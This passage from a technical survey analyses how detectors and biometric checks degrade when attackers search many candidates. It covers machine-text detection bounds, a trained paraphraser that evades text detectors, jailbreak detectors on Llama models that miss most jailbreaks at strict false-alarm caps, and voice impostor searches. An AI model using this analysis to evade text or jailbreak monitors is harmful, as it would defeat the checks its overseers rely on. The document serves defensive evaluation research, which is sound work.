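A conventional test with random attack items would hardly distinguish the three cases. Yet when the attacker picks the best of a thousand candidates, one detector performs nearly as well as it did at a hundred, while another's performance has collapsed. At a threshold of 2.33, false acceptance is the same for the heavy-tailed case as for the normal one, because 1% of candidates pass in both. A stricter threshold of 4 would show the difference, since only about one in 32,000 normal candidates passes, compared with about one in 500 heavy-tailed candidates.

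When candidates' scores have an upper limit of 2, false acceptance stays at zero for any number of candidates. AUC levels off at 0.84, the share of genuine items that score above 2, and separation levels off at 1.4. Zero false acceptance is guaranteed only if the limit is below the threshold. If the limit is higher, some candidates may pass, and if any can, a long enough search will find one.

Many scores have a mathematical upper limit, but that limit is rarely what protects a detector. *Web Scale on a Budget* (2026) studies text search, where an irrelevant document can outscore the right one as the collection grows. It scores documents by cosine similarity, which cannot exceed 1, so it rules out heavy power-law tails when fitting a curve to the highest scores. For each query, the fitted curve may end above or below the right document's score. If it ends below, the fit predicts that no irrelevant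 document will outscore the right one, however large the collection grows, though this is an extrapolation from the highest scores observed.

Even a long test with no false acceptances is weak evidence that a detector can withstand a search. If none of 1,000 random candidates passes, the true false acceptance rate could still be as high as 0.3% (the usual 95% confidence limit). At that rate, an attacker who searches through 1,000 candidates has a 95% chance of finding one that passes.

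An attacker choosing between sources of candidates should also care more about the upper tail of the scores than the average. Suppose a second source produces candidates that score one point lower on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1. Against single candidates, the detector's AUC is 0.987 for the second source, slightly better than the 0.983 for the first. Against the best of a thousand, its AUC is about 0.22 for the second source, compared with 0.41 for the first.

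Yano and colleagues found the same reversal in a related problem. They studied language models that write many answers to a question and submit the one a scoring model rates highest. If wrong answers have the lower average score but the larger spread, taking the best of a few answers improves accuracy, while taking the best of very many drives it towards zero. Yano and colleagues estimate the turning point as

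$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right),$$

with $c$ for correct and $w$ for wrong answers. Applied to the two sources above, the formula gives about 7 candidates, whereas the average winners actually draw level at about 27. Yano and colleagues present it as a leading-order scale only.

The detector is worse off than the scoring model in one respect, because only the attacker searches at a login. The genuine customer still has one score, so an unlimited search eventually beats it unless the attack scores have an upper limit. By contrast, a language model that writes more answers produces more correct ones as well as more wrong ones, and either group can have more of the highest scores. Iyengar shows that as the number of answers grows, accuracy tends towards the share of correct answers among those with the highest scores.

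### This detector or any detector

The attack items may still be recognisable. At N = 450 the example detector has an AUC of one half and zero separation, but the winning scores cluster around 3 with a standard deviation of 0.37, while genuine scores have a standard deviation of 1. A rule that rejected every score between 2.44 and 3.5 would catch about 86% of the winners and turn away about 40% of genuine items. A bank could not use this rule, because a random stranger would pass, but it shows that even this one score still contains information that helps distinguish winners from genuine items. A detector that measured something else might find more.

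To show that no detector could succeed, one has to compare the two distributions of items themselves. The standard measure is total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, explains its importance with two lotteries, one producing human texts and the other AI texts. A judge who knows both lotteries perfectly, and knows that each is equally likely to be the source, can do no better than pick the likelier one for each text. That judge is still wrong with probability

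$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV}).$$

A cleverer algorithm can approach this limit but not pass it, because the remaining errors come from texts that either lottery could have produced.

Sadasivan and colleagues turned the same idea into a bound on AUC. "The detector accepts this item" is an event, so at any threshold the genuine acceptance rate exceeds the false acceptance rate by at most TV. The highest possible ROC curve therefore starts at a height of TV, rises at 45 degrees until it reaches 1, and stays there. The area beneath it gives

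$$\mathrm{AUC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}.$$

If the total variation distance between human and machine text is 0.2, no detector can have an AUC above 0.68. At a distance of 0.5, the limit is 0.875. A detector can catch 90% of machine texts while flagging 1% of human ones only if the distance is at least 0.89.

The bound is a ceiling, and a given detector may be far below it. Before any search, the two score distributions in the worked example are 0.866 apart. That allows an AUC of 0.991, and the detector achieves 0.983. At N = 450 the distance between winners and genuine items is still about 0.46, which allows 0.85, while the detector manages 0.50. (Both distances use the scores alone. The underlying items may be further apart, since reducing them to a score can only lose information.)

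Nor does a long search by itself bring attack items closer to genuine ones. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) calculates how far choosing the best of N moves a distribution from where it started. For continuous scores of any shape, the total variation distance is

$$N^{-1/(N-1)}\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right),$$

or 0.25 for two candidates, 0.70 for ten and 0.99 for a thousand. So the winners soon look very different from random candidates. Whether they look more genuine depends on what the detector's score measures.

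Sadasivan and colleagues also argued that better language models will shrink the distance between machine and human text, which would make detection harder for any detector. Their direct evidence is limited. In a toy language whose distribution they knew exactly, larger networks matched that distribution more closely. They could not estimate the distance for real text because there are too many possible texts, so they sorted all tokens (words or pieces of words) into five groups and compared sequences of group labels. Larger versions of GPT-2 came closer to human text by this measure. But merging tokens into groups can hide differences and never create them, so the measured distance is only a lower limit on the true distance, and a fall in that limit does not prove that the true distance is falling.

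In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) trained language models to prefer whichever of two responses the detector FastDetectGPT rated as more human. FastDetectGPT's AUC fell from 0.65 to 0.35, but the optimised texts were still easy to recognise by their style. StyleDetect, which compares writing style with a hundred samples from the original model, had an AUC of 0.97 before the attack and 0.96 after it. Those samples gave StyleDetect an advantage, but a control detector that used the same hundred to compare meaning instead of style reached only 0.66.

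### Pooling several items

The bound applies to one item at a time. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied the same year, in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), that a defender often has more than one item. For example, a defender may have hundreds of posts from one social media account and need to decide whether a person or a program wrote them all.

Suppose the defender has $k$ independent items from the same source. The relevant distance is then between the distributions of whole collections, and it approaches 1 exponentially fast as $k$ grows:

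$$\mathrm{TV}_k = 1 - e^{-kC + o(k)}.$$

Here $C$ is the Chernoff information, a measure of how easily the two sources can be told apart, which is positive unless their distributions are identical. The bound on AUC still holds, but with $\mathrm{TV}_k$ in place of TV its ceiling rises towards 1. If the distance for a single item is $\delta$, Chakraborty and colleagues put the number of items needed for an AUC of $A$ on the order of

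$$\frac{1}{\delta^2}\ln\frac{1}{1-A}.$$

At a distance of 0.1, a detector that sees a single text can reach an AUC of at most about 0.6. The formula gives 230 texts, up to a constant factor, to reach 0.9, and halving the distance quadruples that number. Some sources would need far fewer texts. For example, the distance would also be 0.1 if one machine text in ten contained a phrase that no human writes and machine texts were otherwise like human ones. In that case, a set of 22 machine texts would contain the phrase, and so identify its source, nine times in ten.

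In experiments, a simple classifier that compared word counts had an AUC of 0.73 with one passage and 0.97 with two. Longer passages raised the AUC of ready-made detectors from about 0.5 to 0.9. Paraphrasing the machine text reduced performance by about 15%, but performance still improved with length.

They also estimated the AUC of the best possible detector, which was 0.58 when they compared single words and 0.97 when they compared six-word sequences. That estimate is less convincing, because they had only 500 passages of each kind. Most six-word sequences would appear in just one passage, so even two sets of human texts would seem to have little in common.

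Pooling can also help against a search if the detector still has some separation. In the worked example, suppose the defender averages the scores of ten independent items from each source, and the attacker submits the best of 100 candidates for each item. Averaging leaves the means unchanged and divides the standard deviations by $\sqrt{10}$, so separation rises from 0.6 to 2.0 and AUC from 0.68 to 0.92. The attacker has used 1,000 candidates in total. If the attacker had instead submitted the best of all 1,000 as a single item, AUC would have fallen to 0.41.

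If the attacker can choose from 1,000 candidates for each of the ten items, averaging lowers AUC from 0.41 to 0.24, because the winners' mean is now above the genuine mean and averaging makes that difference clearer too. The theorem of Chakraborty and colleagues still holds, because it concerns the best possible detector, which could also use other evidence, for instance that the ten winning scores lie suspiciously close together. A defender who only averages the existing score doesn't get this benefit.

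Schnell sees no contradiction between the two papers. Sadasivan and colleagues describe what happens as the distributions get closer, and Chakraborty and colleagues describe how much evidence a defender needs while the distributions still differ. The disagreement is therefore about how close an attacker can bring the distributions and how many items from the same source a defender can obtain.

### What has been shown since

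Chakraborty and colleagues regarded an exact match between human and machine text as very unlikely. Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, worked out how much editing would produce one. In their model, a text is a chain in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. At each position, an editor replaces the machine's choice with probability $\varepsilon$ and may take everything written so far into account. Let $r$ be the largest factor by which the machine is likelier than a human writer to choose any particular next token, taking the human writer for whom this factor is smallest. Detection is impossible exactly when

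$$\varepsilon \ge 1 - \frac{1}{r}.$$

If $r$ is 1.25, replacing a fifth of the tokens is enough. If the machine favours some token by a factor of ten, the editor has to replace nine tenths of them. Beyond the boundary, the edited text can follow the same distribution as one human writer's, so any detector's two error rates add up to at least 1 however long the text is, and pooling no longer helps. Li and colleagues constructed a test whose error rates both approach zero as the text grows, provided the editing stays short of the boundary.

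Many detectors average a score over all the tokens, so a few edited words with extreme scores can outweigh the rest of the text. Li and colleagues also test a small change that limits how strongly any one token can count as evidence of a human author. They prove that, for some amounts of editing, the original detector misses nearly every machine text in the worst case, while the limited version catches nearly all of them. The gains in practice are smaller. With a fifth of the machine text replaced at random by human writing, and a threshold that flags 5% of human texts, the change raised the detection rate of a detector called Binoculars by 27 percentage points.

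*Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) finds that even unedited machine texts contain stretches that look entirely human. It proves that a defender needs more sentences to reach a given AUC as the share of these stretches grows.

Both sides of the 2023 exchange compared machine text with a single distribution of human text. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) objects that no such distribution exists, since a detector has to accept many different kinds of writer. Schnell agrees and describes a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors flagged, on average, 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as machine-written. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%. A defender who pools ten essays from one student could therefore become more confident of a wrong answer if the detector was built around a different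 kind of writer.

Rivera Soto and colleagues next tested pooling against a stronger attack. They trained a paraphraser to imitate particular human authors and avoid detection, and applied it repeatedly to machine text. On single documents it evaded every detector they tried, including the style-based ones. They then averaged each detector's score over several documents and reported the best detector's result. Five Reddit comments were enough to detect texts from the earlier attack on FastDetectGPT. The new paraphraser evaded detection for up to 50 comments on Reddit, the source of its training data, but for only five texts on blogs.

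Teachers often have a student's earlier essays, and platforms keep their users' posts, so Rivera Soto and colleagues recommend judging authors by several documents in such settings. A bank that must decide from a single call cannot do this.

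## Setting the threshold by a false-acceptance policy

A bank that must decide from a single call can still choose its threshold. Owners of identity checks usually do this with a false-acceptance policy, a rule that sets the highest false acceptance rate they will tolerate. The owner scores a sample of impostors and finds the lowest threshold that keeps the rate within that limit.

A 1% false-acceptance cap is incomplete until the owner specifies whether it applies to each stranger, to each attacker who screens a hundred strangers, or to a whole year of attacks. These three versions lead to very different thresholds for the detector in the worked example, whose attack scores centre on 0 and genuine scores on 3, both with a standard deviation of 1.

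| What the policy caps | Example of a rule | Highest rate per candidate | Genuine acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 1% of random strangers get in | 1% | 75% |
| One attack | 1% of attackers who screen 100 strangers get in | 0.01% | 24% |
| A period of use | One break-in a year, on average, from 1,000 such attacks | 0.001% | 10% |

Under the annual rule, the expected number of break-ins that year is still one. If the bank wanted at most a 1% chance of any break-in that year, the false-acceptance rate per candidate could be no higher than one in ten million, and only 1.4% of customers would get in.

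### Fixed and reset thresholds

A tester drawing a degradation curve can keep the threshold set using random impostors and measure how false acceptance rises, as it did from 1% to 63% when the bank's attacker screened a hundred strangers. Sholokhov and colleagues drew curves of this kind for voices, at three thresholds. Alternatively, the tester can raise the threshold at each N to keep false acceptance at the level the policy allows. The curve then shows how genuine acceptance falls.

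To hold false acceptance per attack at $\alpha$ against N independent candidates, the rate per candidate has to be

$$p = 1 - (1-\alpha)^{1/N} \approx \frac{\alpha}{N}.$$

So the rule of thumb is to divide the allowed rate by N. For a cap of 1% per attack, the example detector gives:

| N | Rate allowed per candidate | Threshold | Genuine acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.33 | 75% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 3.09 | 46% |
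| 100 | 0.01% | 3.72 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 4.26 | 10% |

Dividing by N is safe even when the candidates resemble one another, because the chance that at least one passes cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances. For near-duplicates, it is stricter than necessary. The guarantee fails if the attacker's candidates pass more often than the impostors in the owner's sample, and a guided search is designed to find such candidates. The guarantee also holds only on average over customers, so a customer whose voice resembles many others may still face a higher risk.

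The fixed-threshold curve shows how a search would affect a system that is already installed. The reset-threshold curve shows how much genuine acceptance the owner would lose by defending against the search, which requires committing to a value of N. Setting the threshold for N = 100 moves the fixed-threshold curve to the right by a factor of 100 without changing its shape, and lowers genuine acceptance by 51 percentage points. At that threshold, an attacker who screens 1,000 strangers succeeds 9.6% of the time, and one who screens 10,000 succeeds 63% of the time.

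Resetting the threshold also shows the effect of differences in the upper tail that may not be visible at a fixed threshold. At a threshold of 2.33, the normal and heavy-tailed attack scores compared earlier gave identical false acceptance curves. But meeting the policy at N = 10 against the heavy-tailed scores requires a threshold of about 5, which lowers genuine acceptance to about 2%, compared with 46% for the normal scores. If no attack can score above 2, genuine acceptance stays at or above 84% for any N.

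Thresholds for attack detectors are mostly set to cap false alarms, so they can't also be set by a false-acceptance policy. If the example detector has to accept 99% of genuine items, its threshold is 0.67 whatever the attacker does. At that threshold, it accepts a quarter of random attack items, and 94% of attacks when the attacker can choose among ten candidates.

### What retry limits buy

A retry limit caps N for live attempts, so the owner can divide the target false-acceptance rate by a number it controls. Suppose the bank allows three tries per login and wants a caller who uses a different stranger's voice each time to succeed at most 1% of the time. Each try may then admit one stranger in 300, which puts the threshold at 2.71, and a customer passes a single try only 61% of the time. The customer also has three tries, and if their outcomes are independent, gets in 94% of the time,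 compared with 75% when the bank allows one try at the 1% threshold. The real gain would be smaller, since a customer with a cold may well fail all three. An attacker who screens a hundred strangers' voices privately and calls once still gets in 28% of the time.

NIST's limits on false matches and retries for biometric logins together cap a zero-effort impostor's chance of success at 0.5% per attack, or 1% for systems that check for fakes. At the old false-match limit of 1 in 1,000, 50 tries would have given the impostor a 4.9% chance. Biometric Update attributes the stricter limit to better technology and closer agreement with other standards, such as the certification programme of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body.

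NIST requires the new rate of 1 in 10,000 for every demographic group, at a single fixed threshold. The threshold must therefore be strict enough for the group whose members most often match one another, which makes it stricter than the rate requires for everyone else. NIST also recommends that a system reject fewer than 5% of genuine users. The example detector accepts only 24% of them at 1 in 10,000, far short of this. With normal scores, a detector would need a separation of about 5.4 to just meet both figures. Holding false acceptance at 1 in 10,000 per attack would then leave genuine acceptance at 95%, 86%, 73% and 57% for N = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Better separation makes the reset curve much less steep, at least if the scores still follow a normal distribution as far out as one candidate in ten million.

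For many other kinds of login, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) allow up to 100 consecutive failures. The stated reason is to balance the chance of a correct guess against the trouble of recovering a locked account. An attacker who makes 100 different guesses at a six-digit code has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success.

All these limits count consecutive failures, and NIST recommends resetting the count after a successful login. A cap per attack therefore does not cap a period of use. Someone who shares a home with a phone's owner could try four times a day and let the owner's next login clear the count. That makes 1,460 tries a year, and a 14% chance of success at 1 in 10,000 per try. (This assumes a new and unrelated fingerprint each time, so it greatly overstates the danger from a person with ten fingers.)

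A limit on tries per account also does not cap the total number of break-ins across accounts. Five tries on each of a million accounts would produce about 500 break-ins at NIST's rate. NIST recommends making the comparison on the user's own device because central systems have greater potential for large-scale attacks.

Retry limits do much less against fakes. NIST recommends that tests show a system accepting fewer than 7% of attempts with a fake biometric, such as a mask. It allows such systems ten failures before the delays begin. If ten fakes each had an independent 7% chance, at least one would succeed 52% of the time. The chance of at least one success would probably be lower for repeated tries with the same fake, since their outcomes would tend to agree.

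### One fake fingerprint

Biggio and colleagues studied a system that combines face and fingerprint comparisons, and measured how far a fake can shift its false-acceptance rate from the one its owner planned. Many designers believed such systems resist fakes better than either comparison alone, because an attacker would have to copy both traits.

Biggio and colleagues used data from 517 people, with one genuine score and 516 impostor scores per person for each trait. They estimated the distributions of genuine and impostor scores from 80% of the data and tested on the other 20%. The system calculates how much more likely a pair of scores is to come from a genuine user than from an impostor, and accepts the person if this ratio reaches the threshold. At the threshold they examined, the system accepted 90% of genuine users and 0.1% of ordinary impostors.

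They then simulated an impostor who copies one of the target's traits and makes no effort to copy the other. False acceptance rose to about 10% with a copied face and about 70% with a copied fingerprint, while genuine acceptance stayed at 90%. An attacker choosing among ordinary strangers would need about 105 independent candidates to reach 10% and about 1,200 to reach 70%. Dividing the false-acceptance cap by the number of retries would not prevent this, because the impostor needs only one attempt.

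These results assume a perfect replica. Biggio and colleagues simulated the attack by replacing the impostor's score for the copied trait with the target's own genuine score, without making any fake faces or fingers. They concede that this may be too pessimistic. Real fakes usually lose some detail, and the system may also check for signs of life. The 70% is also a rough figure because the test portion held only about 103 genuine scores for each trait. But a result several times smaller would still be far above the planned 0.1%, and it would refute the belief that an attacker must copy both traits.

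### AUC as a guide to a policy

An AUC averages performance over all thresholds, but a strict policy allows only a small range of them. Suppose a detector has an AUC of 0.9 and its scores for genuine items and attacks follow bell curves of equal width. At a threshold that flags 1% of genuine items, it catches 30% of attacks. The surgical robot monitor of Zhang and colleagues makes 15,850 decisions an hour, so a surgeon who would tolerate one false alarm an hour needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.006% per decision. At that rate, the hypothetical detector catches about 2% of attacks.

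Zhang and colleagues tested a tampering monitor for a surgical robot by altering the reported position of the robot's joints. The smallest deviation at which AUC reached 0.9 was 0.14 mm at the instrument's tip for a sudden step, 1.3 mm for a gradual ramp and 0.03 mm for random noise. The clinical tolerance is 1 mm. When they then fixed a limit on false alarms, the monitor had no usable threshold for any of the three kinds of tampering, even noise, which was the easiest to detect by AUC. This held for every limit that their data allowed them to estimate. In the abstract, they describe the study as finding the smallest deviation detectable at an alarm rate acceptable in surgery, but the figures in millimetres come from the AUC criterion.

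AUC can also rank two detectors in the wrong order for a given policy. Tehabsim and colleagues tested detectors that look for jailbreaks in a language model's internal activity. One, MTK, tracks how a prompt's internal representation changes from layer to layer, relative to known harmful and harmless prompts. Another, a linear probe, is a simple classifier trained on the representations at one layer. The table gives their average results over twelve families of published jailbreaks on Meta's Llama-3 language model. The caps limit how many harmless prompts a detector may flag, and the last two columns show the share of jailbreaks that got through.

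| Detector | AUC | False acceptance, 5% cap | False acceptance, 1% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 26% | 83% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 32% | 58% |

MTK wins on AUC and at the 5% cap but loses badly at the 1% cap. Across all the models, no detector that used internal activity caught more than 42% of jailbreaks on average at that cap.

Failures on individual jailbreak families can be larger than the averages suggest. Against one family on Llama-3, MTK had an AUC of 0.918 but caught only 0.2% of the prompts at the 5% cap. Against the same family on the earlier Llama-2, it had an AUC of 0.942 and caught 11%. If the scores had followed bell curves, that AUC would have implied about 73%. When Tehabsim and colleagues let the share of harmless prompts flagged rise from 5.4% to 7.6%, MTK caught every prompt in the family. Nearly all of them had scores just on the wrong side of the threshold.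 Such a small gap barely affects the AUC, because only a few harmless prompts have scores within it.

All of these attacks were published prompts, submitted without any search against the detector. They belong at N = 1 on a degradation curve, where AUC was already misleading.

Partial AUC is a compromise. It measures the area under only the part of the ROC curve that a policy permits. For an identity check that caps false acceptance at $c$, dividing the area by $c$ gives

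$$\mathrm{pAUC}_c = \frac{1}{c}\int_0^c \mathrm{GAR}(u)\,du,$$

where $\mathrm{GAR}(u)$ is the genuine acceptance rate at the threshold that produces a false acceptance rate of $u$. This is the average genuine acceptance over all the permitted rates. The example detector has a full AUC of 0.98, but its partial AUC up to a false acceptance rate of 1% is only about 0.63. A detector that guessed would score 0.005.

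Biggio and colleagues plotted a partial AUC against an attacker's budget to choose among eight spam filters, which combined two kinds of linear classifier with four vocabulary sizes, from 1,000 to 20,000 words. The filters performed almost equally well on unaltered spam, but their curves separated once the spammer could add or disguise words. A logistic regression filter with a 20,000-word vocabulary did best at every budget. Each filter's partial AUC reached zero between 30 and 50 changed words, meaning that it could no longer catch any spam without flagging more than a tenth of legitimate mail.

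Partial AUC still averages over thresholds that the owner will not use, so the genuine acceptance rate at the cap is more informative if the policy is settled. Partial AUC is useful when the owner has only settled on a range. The thresholds it covers depend on which error the policy caps. The spam filter's version covers thresholds that let through at least 90% of legitimate mail, while the bank's would cover those that admit at most 1% of strangers.

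### Choosing by cost instead

A cap doesn't account for how often attacks happen or how much harm they do. *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon, 2006) compares ways to include both. In one example, one event in 100,000 is an attack, and a detector catches every attack but also raises an alarm for 1% of normal events. Only about one alarm in a thousand is then real, so even a low false alarm rate can make alarms nearly useless when attacks are rare.

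One remedy is to choose the threshold with the lowest expected cost. For a login system facing a search, let $q$ be the share of logins that are attacks and $L$ the loss from a break-in, measured in customers turned away. The cost per login is

$$q\,L\,\mathrm{FAR}_N(\tau) + (1-q)\,\bigl(1 - \mathrm{GAR}(\tau)\bigr).$$

Suppose one login in 1,000 is an attack and a break-in costs as much as turning away 10,000 customers. For the example detector, the best threshold at N = 1 is 2.27, which admits 77% of customers. At N = 100 it is 3.80, which admits 21%. At N = 1,000 the best threshold admits only 6%, and the expected cost is just 3% lower than if the bank refused everyone. Cárdenas and colleagues find the same kind of limit. When attacks become rare or false alarms expensive, the best operating point never raises an alarm, and they conclude that the owner should change either the detector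 or the environment.

Owners seldom know $q$ or $L$, and an attacker can change $q$ by attacking more often. Cárdenas and colleagues therefore assume an intruder who can choose how often to attack, within a range, and get a certain share of attacks past the detector. They prefer the detector with the lowest worst-case expected cost. They admit that the range and the share are hard to estimate. A degradation curve is one way to estimate the share for an attacker who searches through candidates.

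### Thresholds that travel badly

Under any policy, the owner sets the threshold from a sample of scores, so it is only right for data that resemble the sample. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds on 200 prompts from a curated collection so that each detector would flag 5% of harmless prompts. On real users' prompts, MTK flagged between 12% and 27%, depending on the language model. Resetting the threshold on real prompts brought the rate back to about 5%, but on Llama-2 the average share of jailbreaks caught fell from 97% to 57%, which shows that much of the detector's apparent strength had come from exceeding the 5% limit.

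*Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) traces a similar error through research on face privacy methods, which alter a photograph so that face recognition software fails to match it to its subject or matches it to somebody else. Of thirteen published methods, ten used the same four thresholds, one for each recognition model. These thresholds date back to at least 2021 and nominally give a false acceptance rate of 1%, but none of the papers explains where they came from.

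The thresholds are roughly right if the software first finds the face, aligns it to a template and crops the picture. Parlayıcı and colleagues measured false acceptance between 0.8% and 2.0% on unaltered photographs prepared this way. But many of the studies used whole photographs. Mismatched pairs then score higher because photographs of different people share backgrounds and framing, and the same thresholds accepted between 2.3% and 5.4% of these pairs. When Parlayıcı and colleagues reran one published impersonation method with corrected thresholds, its success rate fell from 30% to 14%.

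A degradation curve magnifies any such error. If the true rate per candidate is 5.4% instead of 1%, the best of ten independent candidates is accepted more than 40% of the time rather than 9.6%.

### How many impostors a very low rate needs

Verifying a strict cap takes many trials. If a test of $n$ independent impostor trials produces no false acceptances, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about $3/n$. Showing that a detector meets NIST's cap of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent error-free trials, and as many again for each demographic group. A detector whose true rate was exactly 1 in 10,000 would pass this test only 5% of the time, so a detector has to be better than the cap to pass reliably. Dividing the cap by N multiplies the number of trials needed by N. For example, a cap of 1% per attack at N = 1,000 allows one false acceptance in 100,000 candidates, and showing that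 a detector meets it takes about 300,000 error-free trials.

Comparing everyone in a sample with everyone else produces many scores, but they are not independent. A thousand people form 499,500 pairs, and each person appears in 999 of them. Someone who resembles many others, whom biometrics researchers call a wolf, raises hundreds of scores at once. For this reason Parlayıcı and colleagues, who calibrated on 500 photographs, report a sample size of 500 rather than counting the 124,750 pairs.

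Khazem (2026), in *Identities, Not Pairs*, worked out how much the pairs are worth. Let $m$ be the number of identities, $\alpha$ the false acceptance rate, and $\kappa$ a measure of how unequal the identities are, namely the variance of their individual false acceptance rates divided by the square of the average rate. The variance of the estimated rate is larger than it would be for independent pairs by a factor of

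$$1 + \frac{2(m-2)\,\kappa\,\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

In Khazem's data, $\kappa$ ranged from 4.9 to 76 at a false acceptance rate of 1 in 10,000. With a thousand identities, the 499,500 pairs would be equivalent to about 250,000 independent trials at the lowest $\kappa$ and about 31,000 at the highest. At the highest $\kappa$, the standard error is 57% of the rate, but a tester who treated the pairs as independent would report 14%.

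Khazem tested the consequences on images of objects, birds, cars, clothes and landmarks, using eight image-recognition models. The usual method sets the threshold so that the permitted share of calibration pairs exceeds it. Where there were enough pairs for the method to apply, the true false-acceptance rate exceeded the permitted rate by more than 10% in 36% of cases, and in the worst case it was 2.87 times that rate. An added safety margin that treated the pairs as independent should have failed 5% of the time, but it typically failed 8% of the time with up to 30 identities and 42% with 3,000 or more. As the number of pairs grows, the margin shrinks much faster than the real uncertainty.

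One valid alternative is to use each identity in only one pair. Without further assumptions, a threshold set this way needs about two million identities before it can accept anything at a false-acceptance cap of one in a million. Khazem's own method, COVE, needs about 1,400. It adds the two images being compared to the calibration set, ranks their score among those of all the resulting pairs, and accepts them only if the rank is high enough. If one of the images resembles many calibration images, its pairs with them also score high, which lowers the rank of the pair being compared.

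COVE's guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. For a particular set, the estimated false-acceptance rate exceeded the cap nearly half the time, so an owner with one deployed system gets less assurance than the guarantee may suggest. The method also lacks the fixed threshold that NIST requires, and it covers only zero-effort impostors. An owner could extend it to the best of N unrelated strangers by dividing the cap by N, but not to an attacker who seeks out look-alikes or makes a fake.

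## Measured curves in voice, fingerprint and image verification

Sholokhov and colleagues simulated an attacker who searches for sound-alikes. They used recordings of 7,365 people from VoxCeleb, a collection of speech from the internet. They trained the voice software on about 5,300 of these people, set its thresholds with another 40, and used the remaining 1,000 men and 1,000 women as customers and impostors. Each of these 2,000 people contributed 18 recordings, each from a different session, so comparing any two people gives 18 × 18 = 324 scores.

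For each point on the curve, they picked 1,000 targets at random and applied the closest-impostor procedure described earlier, drawing the N candidates from speakers of the target's sex. The closest impostor is the candidate with the highest average over the 324 scores. The height of the curve is the share of that candidate's scores that pass the threshold, averaged over the targets.

The tests used two systems, which both reduce each recording to a few hundred numbers and compare the results. The i-vector system does this with a statistical model of speech sounds, and the x-vector system with a neural network trained to tell speakers apart. A system's equal error rate is its error rate at the threshold where it accepts impostors as often as it rejects genuine speakers. This was 7.0% for men and 8.8% for women with i-vectors, and 4.7% for men and 5.2% for women with x-vectors.

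Each of the three thresholds minimised the weighted error on the 40-speaker test, but with different weights. For the loosest, rejecting a genuine speaker counted ten times as much as admitting an impostor. The two errors counted equally for the middle one, and for the strictest, admitting an impostor counted ten times as much as rejecting a genuine speaker.

At the strictest threshold, the closest of 1,000 impostors was accepted 12% to 28% of the time, depending on the system and the sex of the speakers. The formula for independent candidates would give a much higher rate. If the scores followed bell curves, the x-vector system's equal error rate would imply that about 1% of random men pass the strictest threshold, so at least one of 1,000 independent candidates would almost certainly pass.

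Part of the difference arises because the attacker in this study chooses a person by average score and cannot choose the recording. Two people who don't sound alike may still get a high score on one odd pair of recordings, and such pairs count towards the 1%. The measured rate is the share of the chosen person's comparisons that pass, whereas the formula counts a success if any candidate passes. An attacker who could choose both the best voice and the best recording would do better than these curves show. A crowd of both sexes, however, would help the attacker less than a crowd of the target's own sex, so the measured rates would be lower for the same N.

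### Predicting beyond the available voices

With a thousand speakers of each sex, the measured curves end at about N = 1,000. To continue them to 100,000, Sholokhov and colleagues fitted a model to the scores and drew imaginary impostors from it. In the model, each target $i$ has a typical impostor score $m_i$. Each impostor $j$ has an average score $\mu_{ij}$ against that target, drawn from a bell curve centred on $m_i$, and the scores of individual recordings follow another bell curve around $\mu_{ij}$ with standard deviation $\sigma_i$. Six fitted numbers describe how these quantities vary between targets. The false acceptance rate is then an average over $T$ simulated targets,

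$$\mathrm{FAR}_N(\tau) \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau - \max_j \mu_{ij}}{\sigma_i}\right)\right],$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and the maximum is over the N impostors.

At the loosest threshold, the model matched the measured rates well and predicted 95% to 98% false acceptance at N = 100,000. This threshold is too loose for a bank to use, since by the same bell-curve estimate about one random man in six already passes it with the x-vector system.

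At stricter thresholds the model predicted too many false acceptances. For men's voices and the x-vector system, it predicted a false acceptance rate of 70% at N = 100,000 on the strictest threshold. Sholokhov and colleagues then adjusted two of the model's six parameters by hand until its scores for the closest of 1,000 impostors matched the real ones, and the prediction fell to 54%. The lower figure is more credible, but it is still a prediction for a set of impostors a hundred times larger than any they could check.

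They traced the error to three differences between the model and the real scores:

- The impostors' average scores were skewed to the left, with fewer people unusually close to the target than unusually far from it. A bell curve is symmetrical, so the fitted one produced too many very close voices, which are exactly the ones that a search finds.
- The model gave all of a target's impostors the same spread of scores. In reality the closest impostors' scores varied less, with a standard deviation of 7.5 against 9.6 for random impostors in the case of men and x-vectors, and 9.4 against 13.7 for women. Too wide a spread puts more scores above a high threshold.
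- The scores between any two given people were also slightly skewed to the left, which the model again ignored.

These errors matter little at a loose threshold because most of the closest impostors score above it anyway. At a strict threshold, the result depends only on the upper part of their score distribution, where the model was wrong. An owner who relied on the uncorrected model would set the threshold higher than necessary and reject more genuine speakers.

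### Searching with the wrong software or recordings

All these figures are for an attacker who has the bank's software and the customer's enrolment recordings. Sholokhov and colleagues also tested attacks on the x-vector system without the enrolment recordings, at N = 1,000 and the strictest threshold. They split each speaker's 18 recordings into two sets of nine, one for the attacker's search and the other for enrolling the target. In some runs the attacker also lacked the software and had to search with the i-vector system instead.

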